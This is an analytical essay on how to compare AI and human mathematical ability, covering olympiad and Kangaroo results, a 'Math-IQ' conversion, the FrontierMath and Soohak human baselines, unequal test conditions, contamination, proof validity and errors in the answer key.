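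Epoch AI's argument depends on Chen's ratings, which are one expert's judgement of how hard a problem is for people. A problem that is easy for people can still be hard for models, as the easiest problem of 2025 shows. In that problem, n lines must cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that, once n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle and one fewer line, so it is enough to study three lines. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, whereas the gold-medal models needed paragraphs of algebra. None of the models that were public at the time solved the problem in MathArena's tests.

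The problem with the lowest rating was among the hardest for public models, so solving it may have been more of an advance than its rating of 5 suggests. Epoch AI guessed that the new models just needed more thinking time to find an algebraic way around their poor spatial intuition. That seems plausible, but it is based on reading the proofs, and the ratings alone could not have shown whether it was right.

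Epoch AI did think that the gold medals showed real progress in reliability, because each model wrote five proofs without a logical gap in its only submission. Public models still struggled to do this. In another analysis, Epoch AI mapped Chen's MOHS ratings onto the ten-point scale for school competitions, so that 5 to 15 became a 7, 20 to 35 became an 8, and 40 to 50 became a 9. Public models solved over 95% of problems up to level 5. At level 6, the best of them, GPT-5, scored 69%, but it solved every problem at that level at least once in four attempts. No model in the analysis solved any problems at level 9, but there were only three.

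The 2026 paper was a better test of the strongest competitors. The British team, which came equal eighth out of 117, earned only 8 of 42 possible points on the third problem and 11 on the sixth. If the organisers graded the Chinese companies' solutions as strictly as the pupils' scripts, full marks on this paper are much stronger evidence of new ability than the golds of 2025 were.

### A broader population of pupils

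Entrants to the Kangaroo competition are closer to a cross-section of school pupils. More than six million people under 18 enter each year, in over 90 countries, and the problems are multiple-choice. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) turned 1,747 of these problems into a test for AI models that can read images, and translated them into 108 languages. They also obtained the results of over 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 who took part in Catalonia in 2024.

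This let them rank a model separately at each of the competition's eight levels, from the youngest pupils to the oldest. They looked most closely at Kimi-Thinking-2506, an open model from 2025. The table shows its percentile among the pupils, first in English and then averaged over languages that are rare on the internet.

| Level | English | Rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (youngest) | 47.3 | 11.0 |
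| 1 | 57.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 95.3 | 33.7 |
| 5 | 94.5 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 95.4 | 18.0 |
| 7 (oldest) | 78.1 | 21.2 |

Tested in English, Kimi would have ranked slightly below average among the youngest pupils but in the top 6% at levels 3 to 6, a clear case of jaggedness.

Part of the explanation is that the papers for younger children have more problems with pictures. Pupils did better on these than on text-only problems, while models did worse. But this does not explain why most models did better on picture problems at the higher levels. Torres-Camps and colleagues inspected the problems and found that the easy ones mainly test the ability to see what is in the picture. The harder ones also give much of the necessary information in the text, so a model can reason its way to the answer without looking very carefully at the picture. On text-only problems, models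 tended to do worse as the level rose.

The drop in rare languages is just as unlike human performance. At level 6, the same model falls from the 95th percentile to the 18th when the language changes, although the mathematics stays the same. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly had this weakness, answering 76% of the problems correctly in English and 75% in the rare languages. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their percentiles are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, but they show how much a rank can depend on the choice of pupils, problems and language.

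### A "Math-IQ" of 177

One way to rank a machine without picking a contest is to estimate how rare a person with the same result would be. A 2026 table gives these rarities for the United States, where about 4.1 million people are born each year, and converts each to a "Math-IQ".

| Result | Americans per year | Rarity | Math-IQ | First AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
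| Place on the olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Full marks at the olympiad | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note-3.0 (2026) |

The conversion uses the fact that test designers scale IQ scores to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If one person in N has a given result, we look for the number z such that a share 1/N of a normal distribution lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. Then

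Math-IQ = 100 + 15z.

For N = 8 million, z is about 5.16, and 100 + 15 × 5.16 is about 177.

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate of rarity is doubtful. The figure of 0.5 means one American gets full marks every two years, but two did in 2026 alone, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). The table also counts everyone born in a given year. Most of them have never entered a serious competition, and the table assumes that none of these people could have got full marks with the right training.

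We can redo the calculation with people who entered a contest. If the seven contestants with full marks in 2026 are the best seven of the six million who enter the Kangaroo each year, they are one in 857,000. Or we can use only the 666 people who sat the olympiad.

| Comparison group | People with full marks | Rarity | Math-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US birth year, as in the original table | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |
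| US birth year, 2026 results | 2 | 1 in 2 million | 173 |
| Kangaroo entrants | 7 | 1 in 857,000 | 171 |
| Olympiad contestants | 7 | 1 in 95 | 135 |

Going from the first row to the third makes full marks more than nine times as common, but costs only 6 points. So far out on a normal curve, the share of people above a given score shrinks extremely quickly, and it halves with about every 2 points. This makes the Math-IQ robust to mistakes in the rarity. It also makes it a poor measure of progress: two years of work, from AlphaProof's 28 points to full marks, appear as a rise from 170 to 177. (Whether those 7 points mean the same as 7 points lower down is a further doubt.)

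The last row is so different because it measures how rare full marks are among olympiad contestants. The score of 135 comes from setting the average contestant's IQ at 100, which is obviously absurd. But this is the only row in which everyone in the comparison group took the exam. The other rows add millions of people whose olympiad scores we have to guess.

However we choose the group, full marks give only a lower bound on ability. A machine that could barely solve the six problems and one that could solve 600 harder ones would both get 42 points, and so the same Math-IQ. A harder test would help for a while, but Math-IQ is based on rarity among humans, so the method can't assign a number to a machine that is better than everyone. The best mathematician among 8 billion people would have a Math-IQ of about 195.

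Critics of such tables object that AI has no single IQ to measure, and a model's uneven abilities do make one number a poor guide to how it will do on other tests. Torres-Camps and colleagues found no significant correlation between the reasoning abilities of the models and those of the pupils. Converted the same way, Kimi's results on the English Kangaroo papers would give it a Math-IQ of 99 among the youngest pupils and 128 among those at level 3.

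## Human teams sitting the machines' test

Competitions have human scores because people enter them, but FrontierMath and other tests that researchers wrote for machines don't come with any. A machine that gets 22% on such a test is far behind good mathematicians if they would get 90%, but far ahead if they would get 5%. We can't infer their score from a label like "research level", because FrontierMath covers so many fields that no one knows them all. A number theorist who could solve every number theory problem might not even understand the ones in algebraic geometry.

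Measuring a human reference level requires recruiting people to take the test. The result depends on who they are, how long they have, what help they can use, and whether the organisers average their scores or pool them.

### Averaging and pooling

Suppose a test has ten problems in topology and ten in number theory. Ines, a topologist, solves six of the topology problems, Jonas, a number theorist, solves six of the number theory problems, and neither solves any others. Their average score is 30%, but together they solved 12 of the 20 problems, so their pooled score is 60%. If Jonas were also a topologist and solved the same six problems as Ines, the average and the pooled score would both be 30%. A machine that scores 40% beats the average in both cases, but beats the pooled score only in the second.

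The average score estimates how well one such person would do. The pooled score is closer to what the whole group can do, though the group could only achieve it if somebody told them whose answer to trust when they disagreed. The pooled score also depends on group size, because adding a person can raise it but never lower it. By inviting enough people, organisers can push it far above what any of them could achieve alone.

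Models also benefit from pooling attempts, which is why pass@k is higher than pass@1. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used questions written by 49 research mathematicians. Four of the questions went unsolved in a stage where models had one attempt at each, but weaker models had solved two of those four in an earlier stage, when they had 20 attempts at each.

A "human baseline" can be a pooled score even if the name doesn't suggest it. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, had two or three students answer each problem and kept only the highest score on each. If three students each had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, this method would give a baseline of 88%, although a typical student would score 50%.

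### Eight teams at MIT

Epoch AI held its *FrontierMath competition* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 30 March 2025 to establish a human reference level for the benchmark. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Epoch AI only accepted people with exceptional mathematical ability, such as those with a PhD or undergraduates with a very strong competition record. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

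Epoch AI selected the 23 problems rather than drawing them at random from the benchmark. It mainly wanted to compare reasoning, and models have a large advantage on problems requiring obscure background because they know so much more than any person. It therefore chose seven "general" problems that good undergraduates could understand, and 16 "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, tailored to the experts taking part. Epoch AI excluded an eighth general problem because one of the participants had written it.

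The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, and most solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the best model on FrontierMath, solved 22%. Thirty-five percent of the problems, including every one that o4-mini solved, were solved by at least one team.

Of the 23 problems, the average team solved about 4.4, o4-mini solved five, and all the teams together solved eight. With so few problems, o4-mini's score of 22% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 44% (95% confidence interval). Epoch AI sensibly treated o4-mini and the average team as roughly equal.

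The average score probably underestimates what a team with all the necessary knowledge could do, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields. The pooled score removes this handicap. But where every team had the right expert, pooling also gives humans eight attempts at the problem, which makes the result resemble pass@8, while o4-mini had only one attempt. Epoch AI thought the fair figure for these 23 problems was between the average and pooled scores, at around 20% to 30%.

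Pooling the eight teams' answers helped much less than pooling eight independent attempts would have. If every team had a 19% chance on every problem, the pass@k formula would give 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81%. But the teams' correct answers, about 35 in total (8 × 4.4), were all to the same eight problems. On average, more than four teams solved each of those, and no team solved the other 15. This also casts doubt on the idea that missing specialists explain the low average, because we would then expect many problems that only one or two teams could solve.

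The prizes may have lowered the human scores a little. A team earned one point for each general problem it solved, two for each advanced one, and an extra point for each of the five categories in which it solved anything. A team that solved three general problems would get 4 points, while a team that solved two advanced problems from different fields would get 6. Epoch AI wanted to encourage answers from a range of fields. But this scoring gave teams that wanted to win a reason to spend time on problems they were less likely to solve, and the human reference level counts every problem equally.

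### Correcting for difficulty

The competition problems were harder than the benchmark as a whole. About 70% of them came from Tier 3, the research-level tier, compared with 40% of the full benchmark at the time. Epoch AI therefore calculated a success rate for each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the full benchmark. It published rounded percentages, and the whole numbers below are the only plausible ones that reproduce them.

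| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of full benchmark | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | 8 | 5 |

For the pooled teams, the corrected score is

0.2 × 4/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 52%.

The same method raises the average team's score from 19% to about 30%. Epoch AI used these two results to estimate that the human reference level for FrontierMath is between 30% and 50%.

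Epoch AI could check the correction on o4-mini, because it had also run the model on the full benchmark. The correction gives

0.2 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 37%.

But o4-mini's measured score was 19%, so the correction gave almost twice the right answer.

Epoch AI suggests this is because the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers. This is plausible, since it had picked them to be accessible to undergraduates. If so, the human estimates are probably too high as well. Reducing them by the same factor would turn 30% and 52% into about 15% and 27%. This is very rough, because it assumes that the easier selection helped people as much as it helped o4-mini. But the pooled teams gained more from Tier 1, where they solved all four problems and o4-mini solved only one.

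Chance could also explain much of the error. The three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the weight, so each is worth 13 percentage points. If o4-mini had failed one more of them, its corrected score would have been 23%, close to its measured score. In that case the human estimates need not be too high, but they depend just as much on single problems. Solving one more or one fewer Tier 2 problem would change the pooled teams' 52% to 65% or 38%.

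The range from 30% to 50% is too narrow because it reflects only the choice between averaging and pooling, and leaves out the uncertainty about whether the correction works. Epoch AI also looked separately at the eight problems that required no more than undergraduate background knowledge. On these, the average team and o4-mini both scored about 50%, and the pooled teams scored 75%. Results from the same afternoon can therefore give a human reference level of anywhere from 19% to 75%, depending on which problems and attempts we count.

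Epoch AI expected AI to clearly exceed its 30–50% range by the end of 2025. This forecast is hard to judge unless attempts are counted the same way for humans and machines. GPT-5's 29% in a single run should be compared with the average team's 30%, and its 46% over 32 runs is more comparable to the pooled teams' 52%.

### Soohak's five teams

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with more problems and fewer people. Soohak is a collection of new mathematics problems that the South Korean government funded as part of a competition between AI developers. The human test used 49 easier problems and 30 from the Challenge subset, which contains graduate-level and near-research problems.

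Twenty-five people took part, in five teams of five. One team consisted of mathematics students with two IMO gold medals between them. Another team of mathematics students had one IMO silver as its best olympiad result, and a third had more of a programming background. The fourth team consisted of computer science students who had done olympiads at school, and the fifth of researchers with PhDs. As at MIT, the teams had four and a half hours and could use the internet and write programs, but could not use AI.

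| | Problems tried | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students, best medal IMO silver | 38 | 30 | 38% |
| Mathematics students, two IMO golds | 44 | 25 | 32% |
| All five teams, pooled | – | 40 | 51% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one attempt | 79 | 48 | 61% |

The silver medallist's team was the strongest of the five. The PhD researchers did worse than both teams in the table, and the computer science students did worse than the teams of mathematics students. Several models beat the strongest team, but only Gemini beat the pooled score.

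This is a more impressive result for AI than o4-mini's at MIT. Gemini solved more problems in one attempt than all five teams combined, so pooling the teams' answers would not have put them ahead. But the teams had very little time. Five people working for 4.5 hours have a total of 22.5 hours, or about 17 person-minutes per problem, compared with 47 to 59 at MIT. Participants there who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

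As a result, the strongest Soohak team never tried 41 of the 79 problems. Even with no mistakes on the other 38, it would have scored only 48%, well below Gemini. It was right on 79% of the problems it tried, though it could choose the ones that suited it. Son and colleagues noticed that people tended to avoid long problems with a lot of notation, even when these weren't especially hard, whereas models put in similar effort regardless of length. Gemini's lead is therefore good evidence that it could solve more of these problems than the teams in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence that it could solve problems the teams could not.

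How a team organised itself also seems to have mattered. The strongest team divided the problems among its members and had them check each other's answers. Members of the team with the two gold medals worked in parallel and competed with each other. That team tried six more problems than the strongest team but solved five fewer.

Son and colleagues conclude that contest training, not research experience, determines how well people do on this test. They attribute this to the short time limit, which favours people who have practised finding quick solutions, and the wide range of topics, which makes narrow specialisation less useful. They don't think the researchers were worse mathematicians. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* accepts this interpretation and describes Soohak as mostly a measure of competition mathematics under time pressure.

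The explanation is plausible, but one team of each kind is not enough to establish it. At MIT, most teams had a roughly even mix of undergraduates and experts, yet some solved about twice as many problems as others. The team of researchers in the Soohak experiment might have been weak or badly organised. Conditions also varied between sessions, and people seemed more engaged in a shared room than when isolated.

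Soohak's selection of problems probably helped the humans. When a contributor submitted a problem directly to the organisers, several AI models tried it first, and it could enter the Challenge subset only if all the large open models on the panel failed. The organisers also bought some problems from another project without applying this filter. No one removed problems that people had failed. Gemini was not on the panel, but models often share weaknesses, so problems that some models fail tend to be hard for others too. The time limit and the filter bias the comparison in opposite directions, and we don't know which effect is larger.

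The scores also apply only to this mix of problems. On the full Challenge subset, Gemini averaged 30%, about half its score on the human test. The pooled teams' 51% would presumably also fall on a harder mix, so it can't be used as a human baseline for Soohak as a whole.

### What a better experiment needs

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and algorithms matching problems and choosing participants whose expertise fits the question. It also recommends running a small pilot, paying participants fairly, and reporting how much their results varied. Humans and models attempted the same problems at MIT and in the Soohak experiment, but the other recommendations suggest several improvements.

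Who should take the test depends on the claim being tested. Mixed teams like those at MIT are a reasonable choice for testing whether a model can match strong mathematicians working outside their own specialities. But specialists should attempt the problems in their own fields if the question is whether a model can match the people who would normally do the work. This is hard to arrange in one city. Most of Epoch AI's participants came from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis, one of the main branches of mathematics.

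Participants also need enough time that having more would make little difference. A pilot can show how much time that is. If specialists work on a problem for a whole day and many of them find the answer in the seventh or eighth hour, a score after four and a half hours will underestimate them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what someone does on a test, and competence, what they are capable of. A short time limit can push performance well below competence for people used to spending months on a problem.

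Cowley and colleagues advise considering whether to leave out trials that are too difficult or frustrating, because participants may stop making an effort. On a mathematics test, this could do harm, because it would remove the problems that show the limits of human ability. If Epoch AI had left out the 15 problems that no team solved, the pooled teams would have scored 100% and o4-mini 63%. It would be better to keep the hard problems and pay people to persist with them.

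Soohak's participants received $340 each, or about $76 an hour. The guaranteed payment at MIT was $150, or about $33 an hour, with larger prizes for the top three teams. Prizes can encourage effort, but they should reward whatever the human reference level measures. If the reference level measures the number of problems solved, every problem should earn the same number of points.

A better experiment would also need more problems and several independent attempts at each. With 100 problems, the confidence interval around a score of 22% would shrink from 7–44% to 14–31%. If three specialists worked separately on each problem, researchers could compare their average score with a model's pass@1, and the share of problems that at least one of them solved with its pass@3. These measures differ widely for machines too. On Soohak's Challenge subset, Gemini's pass@1 is 30% and its pass@3 is 44%.

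Even a good experiment is hard to interpret if it isn't fully described. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also calls for a justification if the human summary score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, so anyone who compares a pooled human score with a model's pass@1 has to explain why.

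The main obstacle is probably cost. Having three specialists each spend eight hours on each of 100 problems would take 2,400 hours of work, compared with about 180 for the MIT competition and about 110 for the Soohak experiment. At Soohak's hourly rate, those 2,400 hours would cost around $180,000. Soohak's organisers had a total budget of about $550,000. They paid the 25 human test-takers only $8,500 in total, but paid up to $3,623 for a single new problem.

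## Unequal test conditions

Forecasting a date from test scores assumes that people and machines took the test under comparable conditions. They rarely do, and how much this matters depends on whether the difference in conditions stays the same from year to year. The model that scored 30% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 should reach the doctoral students' 90% in 2027 if the trend continues. If generous conditions added 10 points to both scores, the fair scores are 20% and 40%, and the forecast date is half a year later. But if the developer introduced those conditions only in 2025, the fair scores are 30% and 40%. The model is then gaining 10 points a year and won't reach 90% until 2030.

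### 32% or 11%

OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with Python, scored 32% on FrontierMath, almost three times the 11% that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer. The difference may also come from the problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI used 290.

Python can't explain the gap, since Epoch AI's harness also let models write and run Python code. The choice of problems can't explain all of it either. Epoch AI's 11% is about 32 problems out of 290. Suppose that all 32 were among OpenAI's 180, and that the model would also have solved the ten problems that Epoch AI had published and left out of its run. That makes 42 out of 180, or 23%, which is still well short of 32%. (This assumes that the later collection contains the earlier one.)

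Computing time probably accounts for much of the rest, since Elliot Glazer described the reasoning in OpenAI's run as extremely long. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (words or parts of words) per problem because they kept running out under its earlier limit.

o3 had a similar gap. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that the model scored around 10% in Epoch AI's tests, after OpenAI had claimed 25%. OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed, so the model it released may not have been the one it had announced.

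Good elicitation can also raise a score without any change to the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems and then choose one. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. This rose to 36% when the model rated each proof separately and picked a good one, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, claimed an even larger effect at the 2025 olympiad. He said that prompts and a harness were enough for the public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems, while public models all scored below 40% in MathArena's tests. Epoch AI found the claim plausible but had not checked it in depth.

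Models are sometimes tested with tools that human contestants can't use. AIME contestants have to calculate by hand, but xAI also published AIME scores for Grok 4 with Python. In one 2025 problem, contestants had to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can find the answer, 885,735. Without a computer, a contestant has to notice that a cube always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. The three cubes can then add up to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or exactly one is, and the contestant still has to count both cases. When Epoch AI evaluated Grok 4, no model had yet solved this problem without tools. Epoch AI's evaluator advised readers to disregard the Python scores.

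Network problems can also affect the comparison. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in Epoch AI's test, or 2%. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the others, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been 19%.

Elicitation can therefore bias a comparison either way. A weak harness makes an AI look worse than it is, and extra tools or attempts can make it look better than people who had neither. Testers can correct for this by publishing the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and by giving human participants the same tools.

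Measuring a trend also requires retesting old models whenever the test conditions improve. After raising its token limit, Epoch AI retested only a selection of recent, high-performing models. A line from its older scores to its newer ones therefore partly reflects the higher limit, and makes the models' progress look faster than it was.

### Problems the model has seen before

Past competition papers are widely available online, usually with solutions, so a model may have learned the answer to a problem during training or may look it up during the test. When Epoch AI's evaluator tried to test Grok 4 Heavy on the xAI website, the model often found write-ups of the test problems. Published solutions help models more than human contestants, because even contestants who have practised on many old papers remember few of the solutions word for word.

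One way to detect memorization is to compare a model's scores on old and new problems, adjusting for difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% on a 2020 contest and 70% on a 2026 one, while the human contestants averaged 50% and 45%. The new contest seems to be about 5 points harder for people, which leaves 15 points of the model's drop that may be due to memorization. The new problems could also be of a kind that models are worse at solving.

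Another way is to alter an old problem so that the method stays the same but the answer changes. This takes some care. In one MATH problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three yellow marbles, and he can choose 7 different groups of two. If he gets a fourth yellow marble, the answer is still 7, so a model that remembered the old answer would pass. If he gets a white one instead, the answer becomes 11.

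Most of the 1,010 problems in the Open Proof Corpus come from public competitions, so the models may have seen many of them. A small experiment by Dekoninck and colleagues indicated that contamination affected the results less than the difficulty of the problems did, though they could not rule out an effect. They also tested AI graders with and without the official solution. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of proofs correctly without it and 89.0% with it, and no model gained more than 5 percentage points. Knowing the solution therefore hardly helps a model find mistakes in someone else's proof, though it would help much more if the model had to write the proof itself.

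Private problems avoid most of this, but someone has to pay for them, and the sponsor may want to see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that it was to receive without solutions. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share any of them, so competing developers don't have the same access. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement.

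According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But even without training on them, a developer can benefit by trying several versions of a model or harness and keeping the one that scores best. One FrontierMath contributor, commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought OpenAI was probably doing this, at least indirectly.

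Tier 4 allows a rough check of whether access to the problems helps. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems used for evaluation and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, and five of them were held out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems but only 11% of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped a lot. The difference could easily be chance, because eight problems drawn at random from the 48 would include at least five held-out ones 18% of the time. With so few solved problems, the result doesn't rule out a small advantage either, and the two groups may not be equally hard. Publishing separate scores for held-out problems is still the obvious correction, and it takes no extra work once those scores exist.

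### Right answers without proofs

Someone who has to add up the first 1,000 odd numbers might try some small cases, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, and correctly answer 1,000,000 without proving anything. The same approach fails for counting the regions made by joining every pair of points on a circle with a straight line. One to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31.

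Grading only the final answer rewards a solver who can guess which patterns will continue, and a model with a computer can check many more cases than a person working by hand. In Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, one of the mathematicians who assessed o3-mini's reasoning called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" and admired its choice of experiments that took little effort. Another noticed imprecise language and corner cases that would not pass in a paper. FrontierMath's contributors tried to write problems that defeat this approach, but some tried harder than others. One said that resistance to guessing had been a critical requirement for him, while another had not fully absorbed that requirement.

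Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often a correct answer comes with a valid proof. They took 112 final-answer problems from MathArena and collected solutions in which models had reached the correct answer. A team of thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or people who had nearly qualified, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had given similar shares of correct answers, so someone who saw only the answers would have thought the models were about equally good at mathematics. But when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

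The judges made mistakes too. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%. Judges who reject one valid proof in twenty would make even a perfect prover appear to lose 5%. Gemini's true loss may therefore be only about 3%, whereas marking errors can explain very little of o3's.

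People who can't solve a proof problem often leave it blank, but the models rarely did anything similar. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model had failed to solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. A reader has to find the mistake in each of the others, which makes the models less useful to a mathematician than their scores suggest.

AI proofs have improved a lot since then. In 2025, o4-mini solved almost 20% of the problems from the IMO shortlist, the list from which each olympiad's problems are chosen. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists scores of 71.9% for GPT-5.5 and 88.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Advanced ProofBench, another set of proof problems. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, but a gap as large as o3's is probably no longer typical of the best models.

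Grading only final answers favours the machine whenever we care about proofs. Testers can correct for this by marking the proofs behind a sample of the correct answers. If a model answers 90% of the problems correctly and 70% of those answers have valid proofs, its corrected score is 63%.

AI can grade proofs affordably. GPT-5 graded 292 proofs for about $118, or 40 cents each, and was about as accurate as a human judge. But models shouldn't grade their own work, because o3 judged only 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of other models' proofs.

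Stricter marking can also put AI at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems, while the best model that Dekoninck and colleagues considered for writing formal proofs in Lean solved less than 19%. Putnam contestants don't have to write in Lean, so comparing their marks with the lower figure would have made AI look much worse at mathematics than it was.

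### Errors in the test

Like GSM8K, FrontierMath contained faulty problems. One public problem was misstated, and several models had correctly answered the question as written instead of the one Epoch AI meant to ask. On a Tier 4 problem, the grading program had an error. After Epoch AI fixed it in January 2026, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved the problem.

Such errors turned out to be very common. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the figure at 42%. The new edition corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

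Epoch AI found that all scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Digital Applied and SiliconANGLE (2026) give some Tier 4 scores from before and after.

| System | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |

Most of the corrected scores come from a secondary leaderboard, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 about 75%. By either source, GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled. Digital Applied attributes the increase mostly to the corrections, but the corrections can't easily explain all of it.

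Corrections to the problems can't fully explain why GPT-5.5 Pro went from 19 of 48 private problems to 32 of 41. Even if it had failed all 12 corrected problems because of the errors and solved every one afterwards, and none of its 19 earlier successes was among the problems Epoch AI removed, it would have 31 correct answers, one fewer than it got. Under more realistic assumptions the corrections explain less of the increase, and the rest must come from luck or different test conditions. The earlier score comes from the comparison OpenAI published when it launched the model, so the harness and budget may well have been different.

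Wrong answers in the key lower the stronger side's score more, because more of its correct answers are marked wrong. If 40% of the answers in the key are wrong, someone who can solve 30% of the problems scores about 18% and someone who can solve 90% scores about 54%, so a 60-point lead shrinks to 36. When machines are ahead, these errors therefore make their lead over people look smaller than it is.

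The bias reverses if only the machines take the corrected test. At MIT, the average team solved 4.4 of 23 problems (19%) from the original edition. If errors were as common in those problems as in the rest of Tiers 1 to 3, about ten were faulty. The average team would then have solved about a third of the 13 sound problems, and the teams together would have solved 8 of them. Digital Applied compares the 19% with 2026 scores close to 90%. The machines would still lead after the correction, but by less than those scores suggest. A fair comparison would also require re-marking the teams' answers with the new key.

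The errors also change how we should interpret some older AI results. GPT-5 failed ten problems in all 132 of its runs, but the accepted answers to some of them may have been wrong.

The review may also have missed errors that favor the models. An AI reviewer is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the key, so a mistake shared by the author and the models would not look suspicious. We also can't rely on the public to find what reviewers miss. One of the published example problems contained a formula that made no sense, and apparently nobody told its author for four months, until David Matolcsi noticed the mistake within five minutes.

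### Hours and dollars

A contestant and a model may both have four and a half hours, but many copies of the model can work at once. xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work on a task in parallel and then compare their results. Ten such agents could do 45 hours of work in one session.

Time limits also affect which solutions are possible. One competition problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses two opposite sides. The short official solution answers a similar question for triangles, uses the result for rectangles, and then extends it to the hexagon. Grok 4 instead described every possible line with coordinates and evaluated a quadruple integral. Epoch AI's evaluator doubted that a contestant would have had time for this, so a person would probably have needed a clever idea to solve the problem, but a fast enough machine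 doesn't.

Longer tests, such as KöMaL's month-long contest, can favour people. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The teams at MIT had less than one person-hour per problem. Epoch AI now allows a model up to a million tokens per problem, which would take almost three hours at 100 tokens per second, much less time than a researcher would want for the hardest problems.

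The costs also differ. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt at a FrontierMath problem costs at most $10. Soohak paid its participants $76 an hour, so $10 buys about eight minutes of a mathematician's time. A full working day costs about $600, as much as 60 attempts by the model. The difference can be greater on easier problems. According to the title of Cline's post about the 2026 olympiad, DeepSeek's gold medal cost 12 cents.

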